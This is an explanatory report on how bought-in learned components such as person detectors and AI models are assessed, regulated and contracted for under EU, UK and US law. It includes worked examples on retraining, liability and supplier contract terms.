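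Access to information may be the most valuable of the three for anyone assessing a bought-in component, since even a well-trained assessor can learn little about a remote service if its supplier shares nothing. A voluntary code also does not change the commercial arrangement. The Gujarat auditors already had to hold relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years.

The European Commission is looking at that arrangement, though only for outside evaluators of the most powerful general-purpose models. Its AI Office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, including freedom from the model provider's financial and managerial influence. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, reports that experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal and that the office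 may still change its views.

In the United States, legislators and companies have made proposals ranging from private verification organisations to a government body that approves systems before release. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, says outside assessment has real benefits, including fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise, but warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend. A companion article, CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, adds that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour.

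### Autonomy certificates for agents

Most product certificates don't cover how much a software agent does without asking anyone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs the work, at level 2 a collaborator, at level 3 a consultant, at level 4 an approver, and at level 5 an observer who can only watch the agent or switch it off.

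One proposal is for a third party, such as a government institute, a non-profit organisation or a company, to certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent will operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, arguing that the agent stays at or below that level. The certifier would run private tests before issuing a digital certificate that other agents and developers could read. The certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of prompts and tools, and environment. An adopter could therefore invalidate the certificate by adding a database connector, and the developer would have to apply again, perhaps through a faster procedure if the change was minor.

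There is no established way yet to measure an agent's level of autonomy, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest giving the agent tasks without help, then gradually allowing more user involvement until it succeeds often enough. An agent that fails the unaided round may have stopped to wait for permission, or it may have continued alone and made mistakes. To certify a maximum level of autonomy, the certifier has to distinguish between these failures, and so would need to study the records of what the agent did as well as its score.

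### Should outside review be compulsory?

The next section covers when the law already requires outside assessment. Opponents of requiring it more widely have three main arguments.

The most obvious objection is cost. If a review costs $200,000, a supplier with fifty customers can spread it at $4,000 each, but a start-up with one customer has to recover the full amount from that customer or absorb it. Every significant retraining may also require another review. Supporters can reply that regulators don't have to require the same review for a warehouse map as for a pedestrian detector.

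The shortage of skilled assessors is a harder problem. Wiggin reports that UK assurance firms already struggle to find suitable staff, and a sudden legal requirement would increase demand much faster than training could increase supply. This would probably lead to queues, as at BBBOnLine, or quick reviews by people who don't understand the component. Guaranteed demand would give people a reason to train, but training takes years. A government could start with the most dangerous uses and extend the requirement as the number of assessors grows.

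The most serious objection to outside review is that it can give false comfort. Adopters may test a component less themselves once it has a certificate, so a poor review can be worse than none. Gujarat's old system supports this objection, because its audits were compulsory but unreliable. The best reply is that the new system tested in the experiment made the audits far more accurate. A law that requires outside review but lets suppliers shop for a reviewer would probably repeat the original problem.

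A rule that stopped suppliers from choosing their own reviewers would require them to show their weights and training data to someone who might have worked for a competitor the year before. Accredited inspectors must already make legally enforceable promises of confidentiality, but a supplier that loses a trade secret can't get it back by suing. Some suppliers would probably stay out of a market with such a rule, leaving adopters there with fewer components to choose from.

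## What the law requires of suppliers and adopters

European law already requires outside review of some learned components, but for most others it leaves the checking to the company that sells the finished product, whoever made the parts.

| Rules | Who must check the component | Who answers if it fails | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company legally responsible for the finished AI system, sometimes with an outside body | The same company, to the regulator | From December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
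| EU Machinery Regulation | The machine's maker, and also the supplier if it sells the part as a safety component | Each company for the product it declared compliant | From January 20, 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The maker of the finished product, for cybersecurity only | The same company, to the regulator | From December 11, 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nobody, since it only governs compensation | The product's maker and the maker of a defective component | Products sold after December 9, 2026 |
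| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government, by assessing the whole vehicle | A company authorised to answer for how the vehicle drives | Not yet fully in force |
| UN vehicle regulations | A national approval authority, by assessing the vehicle type | The vehicle's maker | In force |
| US vehicle safety law | The vehicle's maker | The vehicle's maker | In force |

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

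The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as ranking emergency patients or screening job applicants. Others are high-risk under Article 6(1) because they are safety components of a product such as a lift or a medical device. This applies only if the product is covered by the laws listed in Annex I and needs a conformity assessment by an outside body.

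*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that works out the quickest order of stops for a lift normally doesn't qualify, because Article 6(1a) excludes systems used only for convenience or efficiency. Software that keeps the lift doors open when somebody is in the way qualifies even if its supplier markets it as a convenience, because Article 6(1b) includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

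The outside assessor, called a notified body, is a certifier that a national authority has approved for the task. Under Article 43(3), a safety component goes through the same assessment procedure as the product it belongs to. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, which are European standards that give a presumption of compliance. Manufacturers can still do this for a product containing high-risk AI if they also follow standards or official specifications covering all the Act's technical requirements. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by a notified body.

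The Act leaves several industries mostly to their own regulators. Cars, aircraft and tractors were already in Section B of Annex I, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly, and the 2026 amendment moved machinery there too. The Act's rules on suppliers therefore don't apply directly to driverless cars, aircraft or most industrial robots. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must still take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components.

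The duties for high-risk AI systems start on December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for products in Annex I. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, these dates are 16 and 12 months later than originally planned. They were pushed back because the standards and national authorities that companies needed weren't ready.

Systems already on the market by the compliance deadline are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a company that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones afterwards. The exemption gives manufacturers a reason not to improve an old model, even when retraining would make it safer. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030.

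### How an adopter becomes the provider

The Act's main duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells or uses it under its own name. An adopter that builds a high-risk system from bought parts is normally the provider from the start. If the system is a safety component sold with a product under the product maker's name, Article 25(3) makes the product maker the provider.

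Article 25(1), which RGPD's *Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces in its amended form, also makes a company the provider of somebody else's system if the company:

1. puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
2. substantially modifies a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk; or
3. changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

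The last of these could easily surprise an adopter. Suppose a hospital buys a general text assistant for writing letters, and its emergency department starts using it to rank patients by urgency. Annex III lists that use as high-risk, so the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

The assistant's original provider is then no longer responsible for that system, but Article 25(2) requires it to supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the hospital access for testing. The provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. Google DeepMind's warning to keep its robotics model out of safety-critical work is a similar statement, though regulators may not consider every general warning clear enough. An adopter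 should look for such a statement before buying, because it may remove the right to the provider's help.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system went on the market or into use that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. Retraining can therefore be a substantial modification even if the system's purpose stays the same. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Providers can get some changes approved in advance, as the later section on updates explains.

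### The agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to have a written agreement specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment added AI models by name to the list of supplies. It also made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

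The Act sets no minimum list of documents or tests, which weakens this duty. A small robot company could ask a large model supplier for the results of its tests in fog and receive only a two-page summary. The EU's AI Office may publish model contract terms, but they would be voluntary. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that real supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the fixed roles in the Act.

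Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence don't need an agreement. The Act only encourages them to publish documentation such as model cards and data sheets, according to the European Commission's *Recital 89* page. Under Recital 103, this exemption doesn't cover suppliers that charge for the component or otherwise make money from it, such as by selling technical support. An adopter that uses a free pedestrian detector therefore has the same legal duties as one that pays for a detector, but no right to ask how the developers trained it.

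The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, even open ones. Their makers probably can't sign an agreement with everyone who downloads the weights, since they may never learn who those people are.

### Machinery with learned safety functions

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 20, 2027. Article 3(3) defines a safety component more narrowly than the AI Act does. The component, which can be software, must be sold separately and have a safety function, and the machine must be able to work without it or with an ordinary part in its place. The law treats the supplier of such a component as its manufacturer, so the supplier must arrange the conformity assessment and declare that the component complies.

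Outside assessment is compulsory for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" (Annex I, Part A, point 5). Point 6 applies the same rule to learned safety functions that a manufacturer builds into its own machine, though the notified body then examines only those functions.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025) argues that the term probably includes models frozen after training, because their behaviour also came from learning. That would cover almost every model on sale. But Annex III, which sets the safety requirements, refers to hazards that may arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour. This fits a machine that keeps learning after sale much better than one with fixed weights. Intertek also sells assessments, so it has a commercial interest in the broader reading. Manufacturers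 may still be safer planning around that reading until regulators or a court settle the question. IBF Solutions, which advises companies on machine safety, notes that the official guide to the regulation exists only as draft chapters.

Before the 2026 amendment, a machine with a learned safety function had to be assessed under both the AI Act and the machinery rules. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the end of this arrangement and estimated that it would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. The Commission must now add the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation, and those additions must apply by August 2, 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the practical effect will depend on their exact content.

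In the meantime, a machine that meets the AI Act's harmonised standards will be presumed to meet the machinery rules on high-risk AI. Where no such standards exist yet, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of science and technology.

The requirements that the Commission must carry over cover risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and monitoring, but do not include Article 25. Robot makers may therefore have to meet much the same technical requirements as other providers of high-risk AI, but without the same legal right to an agreement with their suppliers.

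### Cybersecurity of bought components

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Most of it applies from December 11, 2027, but Article 14 has applied since September 11, 2026. That article requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours.

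Article 13(5) requires a manufacturer to exercise due diligence when it integrates components from third parties, including free ones, so that they don't compromise the product's cybersecurity. Recital 34 gives examples. The manufacturer might check whether the component has a CE marking, whether its supplier regularly releases security updates, and whether public databases list any vulnerabilities in it. It might also run security tests. If the manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component, Article 13(6) requires it to tell whoever makes or maintains the component and to fix the problem in its own product.

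A commercial software supplier has its own duties under the Act because the software is itself a product. A volunteer who publishes a free library generally has no such duties, so the adopter has to do more of the checking.

These checks cover attacks but not ordinary mistakes, so a detector that misses people in fog could pass all of them. Due diligence also can't mean ruling out every backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some are infeasible to find.

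The Act is less clear about rented AI services. It treats remote processing as part of a product only if the product would lose a function without it and the manufacturer designed the software or was responsible for its design. A vision service that a robot maker rents from a cloud company will often fail the second condition. The robot maker must still secure the robot, including its connection to the service, but the service may fall outside the Act.

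Cars, medical devices and certified aviation products have their own cybersecurity rules. Article 42(3) of the AI Act prevents some duplication for high-risk AI systems that the Cyber Resilience Act also covers, by treating compliance with that Act as compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

### Who pays an injured person

Compensation is covered by the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, not by these safety rules. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier products. EU countries have to write the new rules into national law, so the exact procedure varies by country.

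An injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Software is a product under Article 4. A component can be a physical part, a piece of software or a related service, meaning a digital service the product needs to perform one of its functions. A cloud service that finds people in a robot's camera images would probably qualify, even if it falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

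Article 8 makes the manufacturer of the finished product liable for a defect. The manufacturer of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective and was integrated with the product manufacturer's consent. Under Article 12, the victim can claim the full amount from either company, and the two then settle their shares. A supplier has a defence under Article 11 if the defect came from the product's design or from the product manufacturer's instructions.

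Manufacturers can normally also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect came from software, an update, a related service or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A company that keeps updating a robot therefore remains liable for defects its updates cause.

Learned components could make a defect very hard to prove, so the directive helps claimants. Article 9 lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence. Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect if the company fails to disclose it, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. In especially complex cases, a claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely.

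The directive protects people, not companies. It covers death, injury and damage to property, except property used only for business. A robot maker that recalls 500 machines because of a faulty model can't use the directive to recover the cost from the supplier and has to rely on their contract. The directive also doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product and the software makes the product defective, only that company is liable.

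### A bought person detector, later retrained

Suppose a company starts selling warehouse robots in the EU in March 2028. Each robot uses a person-detection model with fixed weights, bought from a supplier, to stop when someone is in the way. Who needs a notified body depends on how the supplier sold the model and on how regulators interpret "self-evolving".

| | If frozen models count as self-evolving | If they don't |
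|---|---|---|
| The supplier sells the detector as a safety component | The supplier needs a notified body | The supplier needs one unless it follows harmonised standards covering every relevant requirement |
| The robot maker builds in a model sold without a safety purpose | The robot maker needs one for the detection system | The robot maker can assess the robot itself, unless the robot is in another listed category |

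The supplier can therefore pass the work to the robot maker by selling the model as general image software. The robot maker would then have to show how the model was trained, but would have no right under the Machinery Regulation to see the training records. It should ask for them before buying the model.

Even if the supplier has had the detector assessed, the robot maker must assess the risks of the whole robot, including those arising from its braking distance and camera position. It then signs the declaration of conformity for the robot. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, it also checks the model's security, lists the model in the robot's inventory of software components and deals with vulnerabilities after sale.

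In March 2029, the company retrains the model on its own recordings because the robots keep stopping for pallets. The new version makes fewer false stops but misses crouching people twice as often.

The supplier's certificate covers the old weights, so the robot maker can't rely on it for robots sold with the new weights. The maker has to either assess the changed detector itself or have a notified body do it, depending on how "self-evolving" is interpreted. By then, new robots should also have to meet the AI requirements that the Commission is adding to the Machinery Regulation.

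For robots already in warehouses, the question is instead whether the update is a substantial modification. Under Article 3(16) of the Machinery Regulation, a modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. If the robots now need a laser scanner wired into their emergency stop, an unplanned update would probably qualify. If the company could fix the problem by restoring the old weights, the update might not qualify, even though it doubled the number of people the robots failed to detect.

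The AI Act's definition would be more likely to cover this update, because it includes unplanned changes that affect compliance and doesn't require new hardware. But that definition doesn't apply directly to machinery. Article 10(9) of the Machinery Regulation requires the robot maker to correct, withdraw or recall robots that it has reason to believe don't comply, so it can't leave the update in place.

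If a warehouse company had done the retraining and the change was substantial, Article 18 would make the company the manufacturer of the modified robot. It would have to carry out the conformity assessment and sign a new declaration.

If a robot with the new weights hits a crouching worker, the worker can claim from the robot maker. The maker can't argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory, because its own update caused the defect. The supplier's liability depends on whether its original model was already defective. The best evidence would come from running both versions on the recording of the accident and on other recordings of crouching people. If only the new version fails to detect them, the supplier has a strong defence. If the original also failed too often, the worker may be able to claim from both companies. The robot maker should keep the original weights and its test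 recordings, because without them it may be unable to show that the supplier shares the blame.

### Approving a whole automated vehicle

Vehicle regulators mostly assess the finished vehicle rather than the driving model inside it. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in setting out who is responsible. Under section 3, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. The vehicle must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes this as effectively a driving test for the vehicle.

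Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that is responsible to the government for how the vehicle drives throughout its authorisation. This could be the carmaker or the developer of the driving software. The company remains responsible even if it bought a component, such as the pedestrian detector, from a supplier. After a crash, the vehicle's insurer pays the victim under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 and can then claim from whoever was at fault, which could include the supplier. The government has aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

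Under the UN system, which the UK and EU countries use, a national authority approves a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. Other participating countries then accept the approval. For automated lane keeping on motorways, UN Regulation No. 157 requires the authority to audit the maker's safety documentation and have the vehicle tested on tracks and roads. UN Regulation No. 155, on cybersecurity, requires the maker to show how it manages risks from its suppliers. Parts such as lamps and tyres can have their own approvals, but there is no comparable approval for a learned driving model. Shu (2026), in *Smart vehicle rules are tightening as certification shifts to systems*, reports that approval is moving beyond tests of parts to software, cybersecurity and the safety of the full system.

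In the United States, carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet all applicable federal safety standards, under section 30115 of title 49 of the US Code. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve vehicles before they go on sale, but it can test them afterwards, investigate defects and require recalls. Its standards cover matters such as brakes, lamps and crash protection but not how well software drives, so a carmaker can truthfully certify a driverless car without proving that it drives safely. States can require their own permits for testing and operating driverless cars.

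US law treats a defect in a vehicle's original parts as a defect in the vehicle, so the carmaker must organise the recall even when a supplier caused the problem. If the same faulty part is in several makers' vehicles, the supplier must also report it to NHTSA. This helps when a supplier sells the same detector to five carmakers, because the regulator can see the pattern before each carmaker has found the defect separately.

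The American system lets new vehicles reach the road sooner, but other road users may be the first to encounter a fault that an approval test would have found. Approval in advance works only if the authority understands what it is approving, and the FAA's experience with MCAS shows that an authority may not. Under either approach, the regulator gets little evidence about a single learned component unless it asks the vehicle's maker.

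### Should suppliers have more legal duties?

The best argument for placing the duty on the adopter is that only the adopter knows the whole system. With one company responsible for the finished product, a regulator knows whom to question and an injured person knows whom to sue. The adopter can also refuse to buy a component that comes without adequate evidence. If enough adopters refused, suppliers would have to provide that evidence.

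That last point assumes bargaining power that many adopters don't have. A start-up that rents a model from one of the largest technology companies will usually have to accept the standard terms. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, argue that regulation should reach further along the supply chain, because users can't manage risks they never hear about. Under their proposal, the user would remain the main responsible party, but suppliers would have duties that match what they know and control. Their argument is mainly about software agents in regulated businesses, but it applies equally well to a robot maker that can't see its supplier's training data.

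A duty to disclose would be more proportionate than full responsibility for suppliers. The law could require any supplier that sells a model for a safety function to give adopters the model's test results for each operating condition, its known failures and notice of every retraining. Full responsibility would go too far, since it would make suppliers answer for uses they never agreed to. It could also drive away people who publish useful components for free.

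Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires some suppliers to share information with the companies they supply, but it leaves the details to negotiation and doesn't apply directly to machinery. The Commission's planned additions to the Machinery Regulation may not close the gap for machinery, because they will go into an annex of product requirements, where a duty on suppliers to share information may not fit. Until the law changes, a robot maker has to get that information through its contract with the supplier.

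## Commercial contracts between supplier and adopter

A commercial contract can give the adopter the right to hear about the next version of a component, see the supplier's test results and recover the cost of a recall, because it binds the supplier for as long as it runs. A certificate gives the adopter none of these rights. It records what a certifier concluded about one version of the component on one date. But a contract doesn't make the component safer by itself. A court can order the supplier to pay only after something has gone wrong, and the order is worth little if the supplier has no money.

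### The terms that matter

Suppose a robot maker is negotiating to buy a person detector for its warehouse robots. Twelve contract terms could protect the robot maker, and the supplier has a reason to resist each one.

| Term | Failure it addresses | Why a supplier may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Stated operating conditions | The detector fails in dim light, and the companies disagree about whether it was ever meant to work there | It must test and defend every condition it lists |
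| Measurable performance | The detector works, but not well enough for the robot to be safe | Results depend partly on the adopter's cameras and sites |
| Access to test data | A good average hides poor results for crouching people | The recordings may contain personal data or help a competitor |
| Audit rights | The supplier's records don't support its claims | Audits take up staff time and may expose trade secrets |
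| Notice of changes | The supplier retrains the model, and the adopter's tests no longer apply | Notice periods slow down improvements |
| Incident reports | One customer discovers a dangerous fault and the others never hear of it | Reports can harm its reputation and help people sue |
| Version freezing | An untested model replaces the tested one | It must keep old versions running, perhaps for a single customer |
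| Support period | The supplier stops fixing flaws while the robots are still working | It can't predict the cost of maintenance ten years ahead |
| Permitted uses | The supplier objects to a use that the adopter depends on | Some uses may be dangerous, or harm its reputation |
| Limits on withdrawal | The supplier cuts off a service without warning | It wants to be able to stop misuse immediately |
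| Indemnity | Somebody sues the adopter over the supplier's mistake | It doesn't control how the adopter uses the detector |
| A high liability cap | The adopter pays for most of the damage from a defect | One defect can affect all its customers at once |

Some of these objections leave room for compromise. A supplier that won't hand over its recordings might let an independent laboratory run the tests and report the results for each condition. A supplier that won't promise ten years of support might place its weights and training code in escrow, much as the FAA lets suppliers of reusable aviation software do with source code. If the supplier closed, the adopter could then maintain the detector, provided it could find engineers who understood the code.

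Version freezing is especially expensive for a remote service, because the supplier has to keep computers running for every old model. The two companies could instead agree to keep the old model available for a fixed period after its replacement is released. Google planned to shut down its previous robotics model a month after the replacement appeared. With only a month of overlap, an adopter that needs three months to repeat its tests would have to run an untested model for two months or stop its robots, so it needs an overlap of at least three months. The contract should freeze only the model's weights and settings, because the software around them still needs security fixes.

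An adopter that can get only one of these terms should probably choose notice of changes. Without it, the adopter may keep relying on tests of a model it no longer runs. Notice also costs the supplier less than most of the other terms.

### Clauses that someone can test

A weak performance clause might read:

> The supplier will use reasonable efforts to ensure that the detector performs accurately in normal warehouse conditions.

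The supplier could miss a great many people and still argue that it had made reasonable efforts, or that the warehouse wasn't normal. A testable clause for crouching people might read:

> Version 4.2 of the detector, running on the camera and computer listed in the schedule, will report at least 99.9 per cent of crouching people within 0.3 seconds when they are between 1 and 12 metres away and the light level is at least 100 lux. An independent laboratory will test it on 30,000 separate encounters that neither company has used for training. If the detector misses more than 40 people, the adopter may reject it and recover the fees it has paid.

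The size of the test and the number of permitted misses matter as much as the percentage. Suppose the detector misses exactly 1 person in 1,000, as the supplier promised. If the laboratory ran 3,000 encounters and allowed no misses, the detector would fail about 95 per cent of the time, and a supplier would be right to refuse that test. If the laboratory allowed six misses, it would pass about 97 per cent of the time, but a detector that missed twice as many people would also pass about 61 per cent of the time.

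With 30,000 encounters and a limit of 40 misses, the first detector still passes about 97 per cent of the time and the second less than 1 per cent. The larger test is fairer to both companies but costs more, so they also need to agree on who pays for it.

Notice clauses can be just as vague. If the supplier promises to announce "material changes", it decides which changes are material. It may consider a retraining that raises average performance an improvement, even if the new model is worse at detecting crouching people. A better clause would require the supplier to give 90 days' notice of any change to the weights, however small it expects the effect to be, and to keep the old version available for those 90 days.

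### Who pays for a defect

An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses from a specified event, such as a lawsuit by a third party. A liability cap limits the total that one company can owe the other, and it may also limit the indemnity unless the contract makes an exception.

Suppose the robot maker pays €60,000 a year for the detector, and a defect in it forces a recall of 500 robots at €400 each, or €200,000 in total. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, as is common in software contracts, the robot maker must cover the remaining €140,000. It might try to show that the supplier behaved badly enough for the cap not to apply, as Delta Air Lines has tried to do in its lawsuit against the security company CrowdStrike, which the next section covers.

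The supplier has good reason to want the cap. With fifty such customers, it would earn €3 million a year from them, but the same defect could cost them €10 million in total. A promise to pay everyone in full would be worthless if the first few claims made the supplier insolvent. The adopter could ask for a higher cap for safety defects only, with proof of matching insurance.

A liability cap in the contract affects only how the supplier and adopter divide the cost. It doesn't reduce what an injured worker can claim under the EU's product liability rules.

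### The development interface agreement

Carmakers and their suppliers already have a standard way to divide safety work. ISO 26262 requires them to define their responsibilities, usually in a development interface agreement. Frese, Hatebur and colleagues (2018), in *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management*, describe how this works at Ford. For each safety document, the two companies settle:

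1. who produces it;
2. whether the other company receives a copy or can only read it on site;
3. when it must be available;
4. whether the other company sees the full document or a short version; and
5. whether the other company approves it, reviews it in full or only checks samples.

Slides from the German research organisation Fraunhofer add that the agreement must name a safety manager on each side and state the safety targets, including the ASIL. For a bought camera detector, part of an agreement could look like this:

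| Document | Who produces it | What the other company sees | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements for the camera | Carmaker | Full copy | Full review by the supplier |
| Detailed software requirements | Supplier | On site only | Sample checks by the carmaker |
| Test results for each operating condition | Supplier | Full copy | Approval by the carmaker |
| Description of the training data | Supplier | Short version | Full review by the carmaker |
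| Comparison of old and new models after retraining | Supplier | Full copy | Approval by the carmaker |

The last two rows need particular attention when the component is learned, because a company that reuses its agreement from an older, ordinary software project may leave them out.

Timing can cause as much trouble as access. Frese and colleagues give the example of a driver-assistance system whose camera, radar, processing computer, brakes and engine come from several suppliers. Each supplier has its own schedule but can't finish its safety requirements until the carmaker has settled the safety goals. They therefore recommend stating how complete each document must be at each milestone, and listing even the documents that the supplier keeps to itself. The carmaker also appoints a team to assess the supplier's work and recommend acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection.

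Frese and colleagues report that pilot projects in driver assistance and chassis electronics used this process successfully, but they don't measure whether it prevented any faults. They worked from the 2011 edition of the standard. The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), still has a chapter on dividing development between companies, and that chapter also covers production, operation, service and decommissioning. A development interface agreement mainly assigns the work, so the companies still need a purchase contract to establish who pays if the work is defective.

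### Hosted services and the EU's model clauses

Few customers of a hosted AI service can negotiate such a detailed contract, and most accept the supplier's standard terms. Public bodies in the EU can instead start from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which were written for buyers.

| | Development interface agreement | Google's hosted robotics model | EU clauses for high-risk AI |
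|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The carmaker's safety goals define it | Google tells users to keep the model out of safety-critical work | The public body describes it in an annex |
| Evidence | Documents that the companies agree on one by one | The customer's own tests and whatever Google publishes | Technical documentation, logs and an audit once a year |
| Changes | The companies agree on a process | Google decides when an old model shuts down | The supplier must reassess the system after a substantial modification |

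Under the EU clauses, the supplier must test the system before delivery against thresholds set in advance, and also in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. It must keep the system, including any new versions, compliant until the contract ends. The buyer may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, and may interview its staff and publish the conclusions. If the supplier doesn't fix the problems by a reasonable deadline, it is in default.

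The buyer pays the auditor. It also pays a reasonable fee for the supplier's time, unless the audit shows that the supplier broke its obligations. This arrangement gives the supplier some protection against pointless audits.

Other parts of the text are much weaker. The annex for accuracy levels is blank, and a buyer that writes "high accuracy" in it gets little more than the weak clause above. The supplier must update the technical documentation at least after every substantial modification, but doesn't have to announce every retraining in advance. The buyer has no right to freeze a version. The indemnity covers claims over intellectual property, data protection and similar rights, but not injuries, and the clauses don't cap liability. They are only a schedule to a longer agreement, so the buyer has to address these matters there.

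The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* are voluntary, and the Commission describes them as a working document, not its official position. They include a lighter version for AI that isn't high-risk. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells expected most purchases to fall under the lighter version and warned that suppliers might understate a system's risk to qualify for it. He wrote before the AI Act was final, but suppliers still have that incentive wherever they judge the risk of their own systems.

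### Adopters without bargaining power

The written agreement that the AI Act requires is of little use to an adopter that can't negotiate its content. Reed and colleagues explain why even a large bank may be in this position. The developer knows a model's limitations but not how the bank will use it, and the bank may not know those limitations. Some risks arise only when several companies' products interact, so no supplier knows about them. Regulators still hold the bank responsible for the result.

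In theory, the bank could demand the missing information in its contract. But suppliers want to protect confidential information, and the bank can't easily request the results of a test it has never heard of. Suppliers of AI agents also have a particular reason to resist promises about performance, because the main risk is that an agent will do something unexpected, and suppliers can't easily price behaviour they can't predict.

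This last argument is convincing for promises about what an agent will do, but not for every contract term. A supplier can't guarantee that its agent will never make a strange payment, but it controls whether it announces a new model, keeps logs and tells other customers about a known fault. An adopter can concentrate on promises about those actions and use technical controls to limit the agent's access to money.

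Reed and colleagues argue that regulators can strengthen buyers' bargaining position by requiring them to obtain certain contract terms. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority did this for outsourced computing. A regulated firm must ensure that its supplier discloses developments that could seriously affect the service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. A supplier that refused these terms would have lost its regulated customers, so suppliers began to offer special terms for financial firms. The same approach could work for AI. Even official guidance on what firms should ask for would make it harder for suppliers to refuse.

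The FCA's approach depends on many valuable customers being bound by the same rule. Makers of warehouse robots have no comparable regulator requiring particular contract terms, and a supplier could probably do without their business. The outsourcing terms also deal mainly with information and access, so a bank could inspect its supplier's premises and still have no promise about how often the model makes mistakes.

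### Critical third parties

If many banks depend on the same supplier, a good contract between each bank and that supplier still leaves a risk to the whole financial system. This dependence is already common with AI. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026).

Since January 2025, the UK has had a regime for critical third parties, suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury designates them, usually on the regulators' recommendation. According to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*, the regulators can make rules for these suppliers, demand information from them and take enforcement action. Reed and colleagues list the suppliers' main duties, which include annual self-assessments, tests of resilience to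 disruption, and incident-handling exercises. Suppliers must also communicate promptly with the firms that rely on them, particularly during major incidents. A small firm can therefore receive incident reports that it might not have been able to negotiate for itself.

The Treasury designated the first four critical third parties in July 2026, all companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine. A parliamentary committee had recommended in January that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The Treasury has designated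 cloud providers, some of which also sell AI models, but expects the total number to stay small.

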